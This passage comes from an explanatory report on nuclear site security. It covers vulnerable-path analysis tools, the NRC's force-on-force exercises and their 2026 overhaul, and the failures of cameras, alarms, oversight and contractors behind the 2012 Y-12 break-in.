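Newer programs do not assume that every gate is equally far from every door. In Sandia National Laboratories' *PathTrace*, the analyst draws the barriers and the areas that sensors or patrols cover on an aerial image or floor plan. The program then finds the quickest, stealthiest and most vulnerable routes to a target, which can be three different routes. At the invented site with a six-minute response, the quickest is through the fence and door, the stealthiest is through the gate and wall, and the most vulnerable is through the gate and door. Sandia's *PathTrace Use Cases* describes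 studies of a relocated target and of an existing nuclear facility under different response times.

A detailed map has far more possible routes than a diagram, so researchers look for faster ways to search it. *Evaluation of vulnerable path* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses the probabilities of detection and interruption to guide a search through a nuclear plant toward the weakest routes. *A 3D Most Vulnerable Path Search Method for Physical Protection Systems* (2025) extends an EASI-based search to three dimensions to address growing threats from the air and under water, and reduces the number of points the program must examine. Unless someone has shown that a faster method never discards the weakest route, analysts should treat its result as the weakest route found so far.

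Smaller sites can use the same approach. Hutama, Wardaningrum and Riadi (2025) studied the weakest of several routes to a store of radioactive sources at Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia.

Programs that let the inputs vary can also search a whole diagram, as *MAPPS* does. Ozkutuk and Chirayath (2026), in *Stochastic, multi-path vulnerability assessment of a physical protection system*, also let the critical detection point move. They ran 100,000 simulations with five kinds of attacker, including one who picks a route at random, one who rushes, one who stays hidden and one who takes the most vulnerable path. P(I) varied more widely than with a fixed critical detection point.

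The invented site shows why. Suppose the guards' response still averages five minutes but has a standard deviation of half a minute. They then take less than 4.5 minutes in about one attack in six, so even the vault alarm is timely. In another sixth of attacks, they take more than 5.5 minutes, so an alarm at the building's door is too late. The average P(I) for the route through the gate and door falls from 0.94 to about 0.86, while for the gate and wall it rises from 0.70 to about 0.75. The gate and wall route is still the weakest, but by a smaller margin.

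Ozkutuk and Chirayath criticize the traditional EASI model for its fixed critical detection points. This criticism fits the simplified training version better than Bennett's original, which already calculated a separate probability that each alarm would be timely.

Researchers are also building simulations of whole plants. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes one that combines a plant's three-dimensional layout with its computer systems, human participants and security robots. It argues that older methods, which rely on static models and tightly constrained field tests, can't capture how a modern plant changes. That criticism is fair for a diagram with one number in each box, but a more detailed model needs more data, and many sites have only a few trials for each barrier.

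### What the search can miss

A program can search only the routes that the analyst has drawn. The International Training Course warns that its own software, PANL, can't find a path if the analyst has left one of the path's boxes off the diagram, or a tactic that the analyst hasn't listed for a barrier.

Suppose the invented site has a forgotten utility tunnel with no sensor that runs from outside the fence into the building. An attacker who uses it triggers only the vault alarm, which comes too late, so the true score is zero rather than 0.70. Adding a route to a diagram can lower the site's score but never raise it, so if the other figures are right, the score from an incomplete diagram is either correct or too high.

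The tunnel also changes the comparison between upgrades, because better sensors on the gate or the wall would not detect an adversary who uses it. With the stronger vault door, the vault alarm is timely, and P(I) through the tunnel is 0.95. Protection close to the target covers routes that nobody has thought of, as long as they pass through the vault, which is a good reason to prefer it when two upgrades score similarly, particularly at an old site with unreliable drawings. Walking the site with the people who maintain it is probably a better way to find tunnels than any improvement to the search. Insiders and computer intrusions can open further routes that no drawing would include.

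The search can also pick the wrong route because it ranks routes by P(I) alone. According to *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a site's overall effectiveness is the lowest P(E) on any path, and P(E) also depends on the guards' chance of winning the fight. Suppose the guards at the invented site would win 90% of fights with an attacker who came through the wall but only 60% with one who came through the door, where they have no cover. P(E) is then 0.63 for the route through the gate and wall but 0.56 for the route through the gate and door, even though the second route has the higher P(I).

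American analysts therefore usually turn the weakest paths into detailed scenarios, which specify what each attacker carries and does at each moment, and then simulate the fight. Experts also propose their own scenarios, such as a diversion that draws away some of the guards. A path on a diagram cannot represent two groups of attackers who wait for each other.

### The weakest route or the likely ones?

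PANL assumes that attackers know every detection probability, every delay and the guards' response time, and use this knowledge perfectly. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) models a more limited attacker, who can watch a team of patrolling robots for a short time and then gets one attempt. Such a model can show how much of a site's protection depends on the attacker's ignorance.

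One drawback of planning for the weakest route is that it adds more caution to barrier delays that, according to Wyss and Hendrickson of Sandia, analysts have often already cut to unrealistic worst-case times.

Picking the lowest of many uncertain estimates also makes the weakest route look weaker than it is. Suppose twenty routes all have a true P(I) of 0.90, and the analysts' estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the twenty estimates will on average be about 0.81. The site then appears to have a weak route when it has none, and may spend money on whichever barrier had the most pessimistic data. Real routes share barriers, so their errors aren't independent and the effect is smaller. Checking the data for the weakest route before rebuilding anything is still sensible.

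The alternative is to weight each route by how likely attackers are to use it. Eisenberg and Alderson (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, argue that probability-weighted risk and adversarial analysis are separate ways of analyzing the same data, and that neither reveals every weakness. The best design can depend on the measure used. In their power-grid example, which compares risk with reliability, preventing a frequent small blackout cuts the chance of a failure from 11% to 1%, while preventing a rare large one cuts the expected loss from 11.5 megawatt-hours to 1.5. A planner with the budget to prevent only one has to decide whether to reduce the chance of failure or the expected loss.

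The same thing can happen at the invented site. Suppose attackers who don't know the site take the quickest route, through the fence and door, while informed attackers take the weakest. The better fence sensor raises P(I) against uninformed attackers from 0.98 to 0.995. The better wall sensor raises it against informed attackers from 0.70 to 0.94. If the two sensors cost the same, the fence sensor prevents more successful attacks only when fewer than about 6% of attackers are informed. Even a planner who cared only about likely routes would usually choose the wall sensor, because the likely route has little room for improvement.

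Cost can reverse this. If the wall sensor were ten times as expensive, it would give more protection for the money only if informed attackers made up more than about 38% of the total. No site has reliable data on that percentage, although work on quantifying security risk continues. Idaho National Laboratory's list of reports, *Physical Security*, includes an August 2025 pilot study with a nuclear utility.

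A worst-case verdict can also hide important differences. In *Shielded Analysis*, a study of computer networks, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) tested five configurations that had all passed a formal check proving that a safe defense existed against every attack the model allowed. Against a simulated attacker that learned from experience, one configuration kept 22.7% of its computers clean and another kept 80.7%. Two nuclear sites with a score of 0.70 could differ similarly if one had a single weak route and the other had thirty.

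The weakest route is the better basis for a minimum requirement at sites that hold material that could make a bomb, or where sabotage of a reactor could cause a large radioactive release. The design basis threat for these sites describes well-prepared attackers with inside help, who have probably looked for the best way in. Once every route meets the requirement, a site can reasonably choose its next upgrades by how likely attackers are to use each route. This approach is also reasonable for less dangerous material, where a site can't afford to fix every route and the most likely thief will try the nearest door.

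## Testing the guard force with mock attacks

Path analysis estimates the chance that guards arrive in time. Their chance of then stopping the attacker is a separate estimate, which is harder to test than the performance of a sensor or a door because no site can stage a real gunfight.

### From interruption to effectiveness

Guards neutralize attackers by killing them, capturing them or making them flee. The chance that they do so after arriving in time, P(N), is the second factor in system effectiveness:

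P(E) = P(I) × P(N)

Suppose P(I) is 0.90 and P(N) is 0.80 on a site's weakest path. P(E) is then 0.72, so 28 attacks in 100 would succeed on average. In 10 of those the guards would arrive too late, and in 18 they would arrive in time but lose. Better sensors could prevent only the first 10, so an analyst who looked only at P(I) would miss the more common cause of failure.

P(N) has to reflect how the guards would arrive in a real attack. Guards who arrive with seconds to spare are less likely to stop the attackers than guards who have had three minutes to take up positions. An analyst who takes P(N) from a drill in which the guards were already in place will therefore overstate P(E).

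### Estimating P(N)

The cheapest method is to ask people with military or police experience to judge the two sides' numbers, weapons and positions, but their estimates are hard to check. In a tabletop exercise, players move the two sides around a map or model of the site while a referee decides what happens. This works well for finding mistakes in a plan, such as an approach that no guard covers. However, the result depends on the referee, and a few games aren't enough to estimate the probability that the guards would win.

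A combat simulation plays the fight many times on a computer and counts how often the guards win. In a very simple version, everyone still standing is equally likely to score the next hit, and anyone hit is out of the fight. Against four attackers, the guards' chances are:

| Guards | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Four together | 50% |
| Five together | 72% |
| Six together | 86% |
| Six in two groups of three, the second arriving after the first fight is over | 62% |

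Six guards who arrive in two groups do worse than five who arrive together, so response time has to be measured until enough guards are in position.

Real simulations add walls, weapons, lighting and lines of sight. They can repeat an attack thousands of times, but their results are only as accurate as the assumed chances that someone is seen or that a shot hits. They also leave out human errors, such as a guard mishearing a radio call, unless a programmer has included them.

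A live exercise tests whether people can carry out the plan. Exercises are expensive, so a site runs few of them. They usually begin before the guards know about the attack, so the guards can lose because the alarm came late or because they fought badly. Each exercise is in effect one trial of P(E) against one scenario, and it provides little evidence about P(N) unless somebody works out why the guards won or lost.

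### How an NRC exercise works

The NRC has run force-on-force exercises at power plants since 1991. A 2005 law requires them at least every three years and directs the agency to reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the results. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the exercises as they ran in 2025, and an NRC staff background paper from 2026 adds details.

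Inspectors first spend a week at the plant, touring it, studying its defensive plan and testing that plan in tabletop games. They then write attack scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with advice from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command.

The mock attackers turn each scenario into a detailed plan and rehearse it. They come from one of two teams. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, manages one, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage the other. The NRC considers these teams independent of the plant being tested, and its inspectors and military advisers supervise them, but the industry still supplies the attackers.

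The inspectors return after about two weeks. One group of guards keeps protecting the plant while a second group takes part in the exercise. The mock attackers and the defending guards carry weapons that fire blanks and use laser equipment to register hits. Controllers referee the exercise and handle simulated events such as explosions.

At a power plant, the attackers try to reach and pretend to destroy a complete target set. Through 2025, the NRC gave each exercise one of four results:

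- **Effective:** the guards protected the target set.
- **Marginal:** the attackers destroyed part of the target set but not all of it.
- **Ineffective:** the attackers destroyed all of it.
- **Indeterminate:** something distorted the exercise so much that inspectors couldn't judge the result.

The NRC can rate an exercise indeterminate even when the guards win if they used methods that weren't in their plan or training, because it is testing the plan as well as the guards. After an ineffective exercise, the plant has to correct the weakness, but the NRC classes the failure as "green", its lowest level of significance.

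As in other drills, the guards know that the attack is coming and that nobody will shoot them. In an earlier case described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear inSecurity*, the NRC told a plant's owner the date and time more than a month ahead, and its guards still lost. But the mock attackers have advantages too, since inspectors who have toured the site and read its defensive plan choose the scenario. Safety pauses and simulated explosions can hurt either side. It isn't clear whether a plant would do better or worse in a real attack than in a mock one.

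### The record

Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, writes that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 plants and mock attackers had won at 27 of them (47%), even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests. Lyman cites an earlier NRC document for this. The claim can't be checked against the annual reports to Congress, which began only after the 2005 law.

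He also writes that about 5 to 10% of plants have continued to fail each year since the law passed. The table combines the annual reports for 2022 through 2025, which allow a check on that figure. The exercise counts for 2024 and 2025 each include exercises at one fuel facility.

| Year | Power plant inspections | Exercises completed | Ineffective | Marginal | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
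| 2022 | 17 | 34 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2023 | 18 | 35 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2025 | 17 | 33 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If no plant lost twice, 5 of the 70 plant inspections, or about 7%, included a loss. Lyman's range is therefore right as an average, although the yearly figure varied from zero to about 12%. The NRC described the rate in 2022 as one or two ineffective exercises per 20 inspections.

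Each inspection usually included two exercises, so the failure rate per exercise was lower, at 5 out of 140, or just under 4%. Another seven exercises were indeterminate. Counting all seven as failures would raise the rate to nearly 9%.

Security has probably improved since the 1990s, because plants began to fail the exercises less often even though the NRC made the assumed attacker stronger after 2001. Lyman agrees that security improved significantly. But the NRC also changed the exercises, so the fall in the failure rate from 47% to 7% doesn't measure the improvement precisely.

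NRC staff still thought the exercises were useful in 2026. They wrote in the NRC background paper that mock attacks keep revealing weaknesses inspectors can't see in a plant's written plans, even at plants that have been through several exercises.

### When guards see the test first

If guards know the scenario of a mock attack in advance, including where the attackers will come from, they can prepare for it. Evaluators then learn almost nothing from a win about how the guards would handle a different attack. In 2004, DOE's inspector general found that guards at the department's Y-12 plant had seen computer simulations of the scenarios before a mock attack.

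In a second case, after the July 2012 break-in at the plant, DOE sent inspectors to examine the guard force, partly with a written knowledge test. The night before the test, an inspector found a copy, with answers, in the patrol vehicle of the guard supervisor escorting him.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) describes how the test reached the guards. The inspectors had emailed it to a few "trusted agents", people allowed to see test material in advance, who were to check that the questions fitted the site. One of these agents, who worked for the company that ran Y-12, forwarded the test to a manager at the guard company. An officer there described it at a meeting as a set of revised job knowledge questions and sent it to the shift captains. At least two captains passed it on, and a lieutenant made copies for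 the guards.

Everyone involved denied intending to cheat. The inspector general had no direct evidence against them but doubted their account, partly because the document was clearly marked as a test. The officer had also warned in his email that it would not be a good idea for a guard "to have these in hand during an audit". The operator of Y-12 then formally ordered the guard company to correct the problems behind the leak, and the company's reply included a second version of the email without those words. The officer said he had included that version by mistake, and the company fired him.

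The arrangement made a leak likely, though carelessness could explain much of what happened. The federal security official at Y-12 had also received the test but thought it wasn't his job to comment, so a contractor reviewed a test of its own performance. A senior contractor official said he had handled inspection material in a similar way at another high-security site. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General concluded that other tests might have leaked unnoticed and that this leak was discovered only by luck.

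An NRC exercise can't eliminate the risk of a leak, because somebody at the plant has to know the scenario to run it safely. Plant staff prepare the controllers' instructions, and the plant can object in advance to parts of the scenario it finds unrealistic, so more people know the plan and could leak it.

### The 2026 change

The industry has long wanted to run these exercises itself. According to Lyman, the NRC was about to adopt such a plan in 2001, under which its staff would only observe, when the September 11 attacks made weaker security politically unpopular. In July 2025, the Nuclear Energy Institute again asked the NRC to stop leading exercises.

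Through 2025, the NRC led two exercises at each plant every three years and observed one that the plant ran. In January 2026 the NRC reduced its own exercises to one, a change the commissioners had approved in 2024. A month later, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) set out what the agency's staff wanted instead. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the commissioners' decision, which the NRC announced on April 3.

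| | Staff proposal | Approved through 2028 | Approved after 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC-led exercises per three years | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Plant-led exercises that the NRC observes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Scenario for the NRC-led exercise | NRC, or the plant with NRC approval | Same as the staff proposal | No NRC-led exercise |
| Formal "effective" or "ineffective" result | No | No | No |

The commissioners accepted the staff's ideas about scenarios and results but rejected the second exercise. They also added the switch to observation, which the staff hadn't proposed. The NRC will lead exercises through the end of 2028, although some accounts give that year as the date of the switch. The staff have until June 2028 to explain how the new system will work.

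King gave good reasons for holding two exercises. A single exercise can end quickly, involve only a few of the guards or test only a narrow kind of attack. If bad weather or a technical problem spoils it, inspectors have to come back.

The NRC defends the wider changes mainly on grounds of efficiency. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) puts the resources needed for security inspections at about half the previous level. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, gave two more reasons in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said plants will help make scenarios more realistic because they know their own buildings better than the NRC does. He also said both sides will learn more if they stop worrying about who won. The NRC would still choose the target, he said.

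In March, the agency's chair, Ho Nieh, had defended its planned security cuts by calling nuclear plants well protected and "probably not the most attractive target" (Camacho, 2026, *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture*). That argument concerns how likely an attack is, whereas the exercises test whether the guards could stop one.

Critics object mainly that plants will test themselves. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compared the future exercises to professional wrestling and said the conflict of interest would violate the law. According to Gardner (2026), the NRC replied that changing the exercises from pass-or-fail tests to training would make such conflicts much less of a concern.

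The NRC is partly right, because a plant has less reason to cheat if it can't fail the exercise. But the owner would still have to pay to fix any weakness an exercise revealed, which would give it a reason not to look too hard for them. The same problem comes up when AI companies test their own systems by attacking them.

Critics can also draw a strong argument from a background paper by the NRC's own staff, which lists three protections against conflicts of interest: independent attackers, standard laser equipment supplied by the government, and scenarios written by the NRC. None of these applies when the NRC observes a plant's own exercise. The commissioners could add new protections before 2029, but they have already told the staff to prepare for exercises without NRC-provided equipment and attackers.

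Mock attacks can be realistic without giving up that independence. Under the staff proposal, plant employees could have written detailed scenarios, while the NRC chose the targets, the direction of attack and the attackers' capabilities, and then led the exercise. This would have drawn on their knowledge of the plant without letting the plant run its own test, although more people there would have known the scenario in advance.

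It is less clear that the change is illegal. Under the law, the Commission "shall conduct" the evaluations, and only watching an exercise may not count as conducting it. But the law also lets the Commission decide which protections against conflicts of interest are necessary. The NRC's lawyers did not object to the staff proposal, but it didn't include the switch to observation.

Two other changes, which the staff could make without a vote, affect how to interpret a win. The staff plan to use a scoring system, which the industry is developing, to limit how many of the DBT's capabilities a single scenario can include. They also plan to stop live testing of some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly and assess them in other inspections instead. King acknowledged that people might conclude that the exercises no longer test the full DBT. They would be partly correct if the limit makes scenarios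 easier.

Without formal results, the public will also lose the count of ineffective exercises once the old system ends. The NRC will still have to report to Congress, but if plants start losing to mock attackers more often after 2028, people outside the NRC may not find out.

### What a pass shows

When a plant passes a mock attack, its guards have beaten one team in one scenario, on a day when they expected it. This is useful evidence that the plan can work, but it doesn't measure P(E).

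If the guards win both of two exercises, the confidence calculation used for sensors gives 95% confidence only that they would win at least 22% of such exercises. That lower bound is 5% after one win and 61% after six wins in a row. Six exercises took nine years at two per inspection, and many of the guards may have left by then.

This calculation ignores what the NRC knows about other plants. Suppose that nine plants in ten would win 98% of their exercises, and the tenth would win only 70%. The weak plant would still win two in a row about half the time. Two wins would therefore lower the chance that a plant is the weak one only from 10% to about 5%, while a loss in the first exercise would raise it to more than 60%. Mock attacks are much better at exposing a weak plant than at proving a plant is strong.

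The evidence from a mock attack also depends on the scenario. If guards stop an attack on the plant's weakest point, that is good evidence that they could stop easier attacks, but only if inspectors have correctly identified the weakest point. It is little evidence that they could stop an attacker stronger than the DBT.

The old results also didn't separate easy wins from narrow ones. An exercise was rated "effective" if the guards stopped every attacker at the fence, but it could get the same rating if the last guard standing stopped the last attacker outside the final room. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security* recommends that the NRC pay more attention to this "margin to failure". Inspectors could record how far the attackers got, how many guards were left and how much time remained. A plant would learn more from these figures than from the word "effective", and the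 NRC could collect them without declaring a winner.

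## The 2012 break-in at Y-12

Early on July 28, 2012, three protesters cut through the fences around a building where the Department of Energy stores highly enriched uranium, at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They painted slogans on the outside wall and were still there when a guard drove up. Y-12 expected to spend about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the best-protected sites in the country.

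The main public account is the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), published a month after the break-in. Officials added details in congressional hearings, and the Sixth Circuit's appeal ruling in the criminal case, *United States v. Walli* (2015), sets out the facts that both sides accepted.

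### The night of July 28

The protesters were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old Catholic nun, and two Army veterans, Michael Walli, 63, and Greg Boertje-Obed, 57. They opposed nuclear weapons on religious grounds. They came over a ridge on the north side of the plant with bolt cutters, small hammers, paint, banners and human blood.

The inspector general counted three fences, while the court counted four. Daniel Poneman, then DOE's deputy secretary, explained the difference in sworn testimony at a September 2012 hearing, published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013). The protesters first got through an outer fence along the ridge, which has "no trespassing" signs but no sensors. They then got through three more fences, with sensors and cameras, that protect the area containing the storage building.

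The protesters set off alarms as they crossed the inner fences. An officer stationed inside the storage building, right beside where they were cutting, looked for the cause with a movable camera but didn't see them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. The protesters reached the building, hung banners, splashed blood, sang hymns and struck a corner of the wall with hammers. Officers who heard the hammering thought it was maintenance work.

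A single officer eventually arrived by car. He told investigators that he noticed the protesters only when they walked up to the vehicle and surrendered. They offered him bread and read him a statement. A supervisor then came and took control, and a lieutenant locked down the whole protected area.

DOE classified the timeline, so the public record has only rough and conflicting figures for how long this took:

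- The chairman of a second hearing, in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), said the protesters got through the fences at around 4:20 a.m.
- The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Security at Y-12 nun too good* (2012), a column by two investigators at the watchdog group POGO, says guards responded at around 4:30.
- POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* says the protesters were at the building for 20 minutes before a guard came.
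- Walli said they were at the plant for at least two hours, according to Huotari (2012), in *Y-12 cameras weren't working, guards failed to react, federal letter says*.

Walli's figure may include the walk from the outer fence, where nothing would have detected them, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the others. Poneman testified that if the system had worked, guards would have arrived within one or two minutes of the first alarms. Even on the most favorable reading of the public figures, they took about ten minutes, several times as long.

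### The alarms went off

The sensors worked, and the inspector general found that the guard force knew immediately that several alarms had gone off around the building. But nobody promptly established what had caused them, so the alarms didn't count as detection.

A fixed camera covering the place where the protesters got in had been out of service for about six months. Glenn Podonsky, DOE's chief of health, safety and security, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that his inspectors had found two broken cameras. One took 24 hours to repair, and the other only needed a circuit breaker reset.

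The officer in the storage building used a camera that could pan, tilt and zoom. Y-12's rules allowed guards to assess alarms with such a camera only if it was locked in position, because an intruder can see where a moving camera is pointing and stay out of its view. Guard force officials said they had thought using the camera was acceptable. The camera did show the protesters breaching the barriers, but the officer missed them on the screen.

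One piece of equipment also had a broken feature, which the inspector general's public report doesn't identify. If the feature had worked, somebody would probably have detected the protesters as soon as they entered the fenced zone. Staff had tested only whether the equipment was sending a feed, and they didn't know how long the feature had been broken.

### Delay and response

Once the protesters had set off the alarms, only chain-link fences stood between them and the wall of the building. The designers had planned another barrier there, of a kind that Y-12 used elsewhere in the protected area. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for Y-12, dropped it before the building was finished in 2008. One official told the inspector general that the building was strong enough without the barrier, while others said NNSA dropped it for financial reasons.

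The inspector general thought that such a barrier would have complicated or delayed the intrusion, and might have prevented it. The barrier would have been well placed, after the first sensors, but the extra delay would have helped the guards only if they had used the time to find out what was happening. A heavier barrier might have stopped three people with bolt cutters, but it would have delayed a well-equipped team for a few minutes, during which officers would have kept ignoring the alarms.

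In December 2011, NNSA told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget. By the time of the break-in, the guard company had responded by ending nightly patrols of the interior and reducing the number of roving patrols. It had also announced plans to cut 70 jobs, but canceled them afterward.

The dispatchers reached both the first officer and the supervisor by cell phone, although the site's security plans generally prohibited this. A radio call would have let every guard hear what was happening and would also have been recorded. The inspector general noted that the lack of a complete record may have made it harder for managers to reconstruct the events.

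The first officer briefly stayed in his vehicle to answer a call from a supervisor. When he got out, he didn't draw his weapon or secure the area, and he let the protesters walk around and take things out of their backpacks. The supervisor told him to keep watch while the supervisor put on protective gear, but according to the inspector general, the officer kept looking at other parts of the site.

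The officer, Kirk Garland, disputed part of this account. He had 30 years of experience at nuclear weapons sites, and Y-12's guard company fired him, allegedly for turning his back on the protesters. In POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, he says he doesn't recall doing so, and Rice says he never took his eyes off them. Either way, his conduct had little to do with the failure at the fences, because a saboteur would already have had several minutes at the wall by the time he arrived.

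### Hundreds of false alarms

Guards at Y-12 had good reason to expect an alarm to be false. At the hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013), the subcommittee's ranking member said there were hundreds of false alarms a day. Even 200 a day would be one about every seven minutes. Gregory Friedman, the inspector general, blamed them partly on squirrels and other animals, and said the guards had become somewhat numb to the alarms.

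A new alarm system, Argus, had probably made this worse. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) found that false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25% when Y-12 installed Argus. It was more sensitive than the old system, but Y-12 had connected it to the old sensors and wiring cabinets to save money. The changeover began around the end of 2011, about seven months before the break-in.

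The upgrade also took maintenance workers away from repairs. They had to install the new equipment as well as keep the existing equipment running, and Y-12 didn't hire more of them, so the backlog of broken equipment grew.

Y-12 rated its cameras "security significant" rather than "critical", so they did not get top priority for repair. The Pantex weapons plant in Texas rated its cameras critical. DOE required sites to start repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but NNSA's policy set no time limit. A senior contractor official told the inspector general that Y-12 repaired critical items within 5 to 10 days, then acknowledged that this was only a goal. Within 24 hours of the break-in, Y-12 reclassified the cameras as critical.

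### Temporary measures that became permanent

When equipment broke, Y-12 used compensatory measures, such as sending an officer to check the site of an alarm. This is a reasonable substitute for a camera for a day or two, but the measures lasted much longer. Neile Miller, a senior NNSA official, told the House Armed Services Committee in written answers that they were often cheaper than repairs, so the contractor had little incentive to fix the equipment. One federal official told the inspector general that some equipment might never be repaired because of the cost.

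A guard sent to check an alarm as a compensatory measure for a broken camera can identify an intruder, but is also much slower than the camera. Suppose an intruder at a hypothetical site needs five minutes after the first alarm to reach the target and finish the job. With a working camera, an operator takes 30 seconds to confirm the alarm and the guards need another three minutes to get into position, so they arrive with a minute and a half to spare. If the camera is out and a guard needs three minutes to drive over and look, the full response takes six minutes, which is a minute too late.

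When a camera is out, assessing an alarm depends on a guard going to look. At Y-12 no guard went promptly, and with hundreds of alarms a day, guards could hardly have driven out to every one. Officers starting a shift didn't receive a list of broken equipment, so they often discovered that a camera was out only when they tried to use it.

The guards said that communication about maintenance work was also poor. Crews often appeared near the storage building at night without warning, they said, so the hammering didn't alarm them. NNSA questioned this. Plant officials confirmed that some crews worked early in the morning but said that the guard company took part in a process for approving the work. The inspector general couldn't reconcile the two accounts.

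### Two contractors and a distant supervisor

Two companies shared responsibility for security. Babcock & Wilcox Y-12 operated the plant and maintained the sensors and cameras, while WSI Oak Ridge supplied the guards. NNSA had a direct contract with each, so WSI couldn't order Babcock & Wilcox to fix the cameras that WSI's guards relied on.

Users of the new alarm system had warned about it before it went into service. By October 2011 they had listed almost 200 problems, 36 of them critical to its operation. Some maps, for example, included unnecessary details such as parking lots, which made it harder for operators to locate an alarm. According to the inspector general's 2015 audit, the project's managers put off dealing with the problems until after the changeover and asked security officials not to raise them at daily meetings.

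Federal officials at the site knew about the broken equipment too. They told the inspector general that under NNSA's system of contractor self-assurance, they couldn't make the contractor do repairs if it had identified the problem and put a compensatory measure in place. A later task force led by Brigadier General Sandra Finan called this approach "eyes on, hands off" and found similar weaknesses in security management across NNSA.

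NNSA's quarterly reports on Y-12 drew on the contractors' self-assessments. The results were good, and in fiscal year 2011 the operator received an "excellent" rating for security in an evaluation whose first draft it had written. The rating contributed to a $51 million incentive payment, which also covered the operator's other work.

Other assessments had given warnings, but they either covered only part of the system or didn't lead to lasting repairs.

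| When | Assessment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Full inspection by DOE's independent oversight office | Serious problems, which Y-12 addressed in 2009 |
| 2010 | Classified DOE inspection, reported by the *Washington Post* | Broken cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards |
| Fiscal year 2011 | NNSA's evaluation of the operator | "Excellent" for security |
| May 2012 | DOE review of the alarm system | High probability of detecting intruders |
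| Every day | List of all degraded equipment | Nobody assessed the combined effect |

NNSA cited the May 2012 review in its defense. The inspector general didn't dispute the review's finding but pointed out that the review had covered only the alarm system. At the time of the review, two months before the break-in, the fixed camera had already been out for about four months. Detection also depends on assessing alarms, and that assessment failed in July.

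The daily list was the best chance to find the problem, but the contractor and federal officials who received it never worked out whether the outages together left a whole section of the site poorly protected. According to Miller's written answers, Y-12's vulnerability analysis team likewise chose compensatory measures case by case and did not look at the broader implications. A missing camera, a noisy sensor and a reduced patrol may each be tolerable alone but not together at the same fence on the same night.

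Thomas D'Agostino, then head of NNSA, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that when reports contain too many indicators, "the real indicator gets lost in the noise". He was talking about his managers, but the guards had the same problem with their alarms.

### Firings, contracts and a criminal case

Y-12 suspended nuclear operations for about two weeks while workers received extra security training. The top six leaders at the two contractors retired or lost their positions. NNSA reassigned its chief of nuclear security and its senior security official at the site. Poneman testified that five members of the guard force were fired, demoted or suspended without pay. POGO and the chairman of the House subcommittee complained that Garland was the only one fired, and that more senior people had been allowed to retire or move to other jobs.

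NNSA placed the guard company under the plant's operator so one organization was responsible for both the guards and their equipment. NNSA also formally asked the operator to show why it should keep its own contract. In late September the operator announced it would end the guard company's contract. By then, inspectors had found the leaked answers to the guards' written test.

Miller wrote that a single contract would probably be more expensive, and it didn't guarantee that the operator would spend money on cameras. But it did remove one excuse for late repairs, since the same managers now had to deal with the consequences.

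Prosecutors first charged the protesters with damaging government property and with trespassing, a misdemeanor. When the three refused to plead guilty, prosecutors replaced the trespassing charge with one under the Sabotage Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Under the act, sabotage means damaging defense property with intent to interfere with the national defense, whether or not any radiation escapes. A jury convicted them on both counts. The judge sentenced Rice to 35 months in prison and the two men to 62 months each.

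In May 2015 the Sixth Circuit reversed the sabotage convictions by two votes to one. The majority held that the government had to prove that the protesters meant to impair the country's ability to wage war or defend itself, or knew that they almost certainly would. The protest had caused about $8,000 of damage, delayed a shipment and led to the shutdown, but the court found that it did not affect that ability. Judge Boggs dissented, arguing that the law sets no minimum amount of interference and that a jury could reasonably conclude that the three wanted to obstruct the production of nuclear weapons.

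The court upheld the convictions for damaging property but ordered new sentences. It expected the recommended terms to be substantially shorter than the time the protesters had already served.

### The repairs

Y-12 fixed the broken cameras within days, though one failed again soon after. It also added barriers around the storage building and took steps to reduce false alarms. Replacing the old equipment that caused many of those alarms was much harder.

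Y-12 finished the Argus project in 2013, at a cost of more than $50 million. Y-12 had been planning the project since 2004, although POGO described it as a result of the break-in. The 2015 audit found that the project had met its schedule, budget and formal requirements but not the site's security needs. From May 2012 to July 2014, false and nuisance alarms made up more than 35% of the alarms operators handled in an average month. Operators said these alarms kept distracting them from their work.

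A review by outside experts estimated that meeting the site's remaining security needs and making Argus work as intended would cost about $300 million. NNSA said the true cost was unknown. Until the problems were fixed, Y-12 planned to use extra staff as a compensatory measure. NNSA also said it was replacing the worst sensors and had begun to track how long repairs and compensatory measures lasted.

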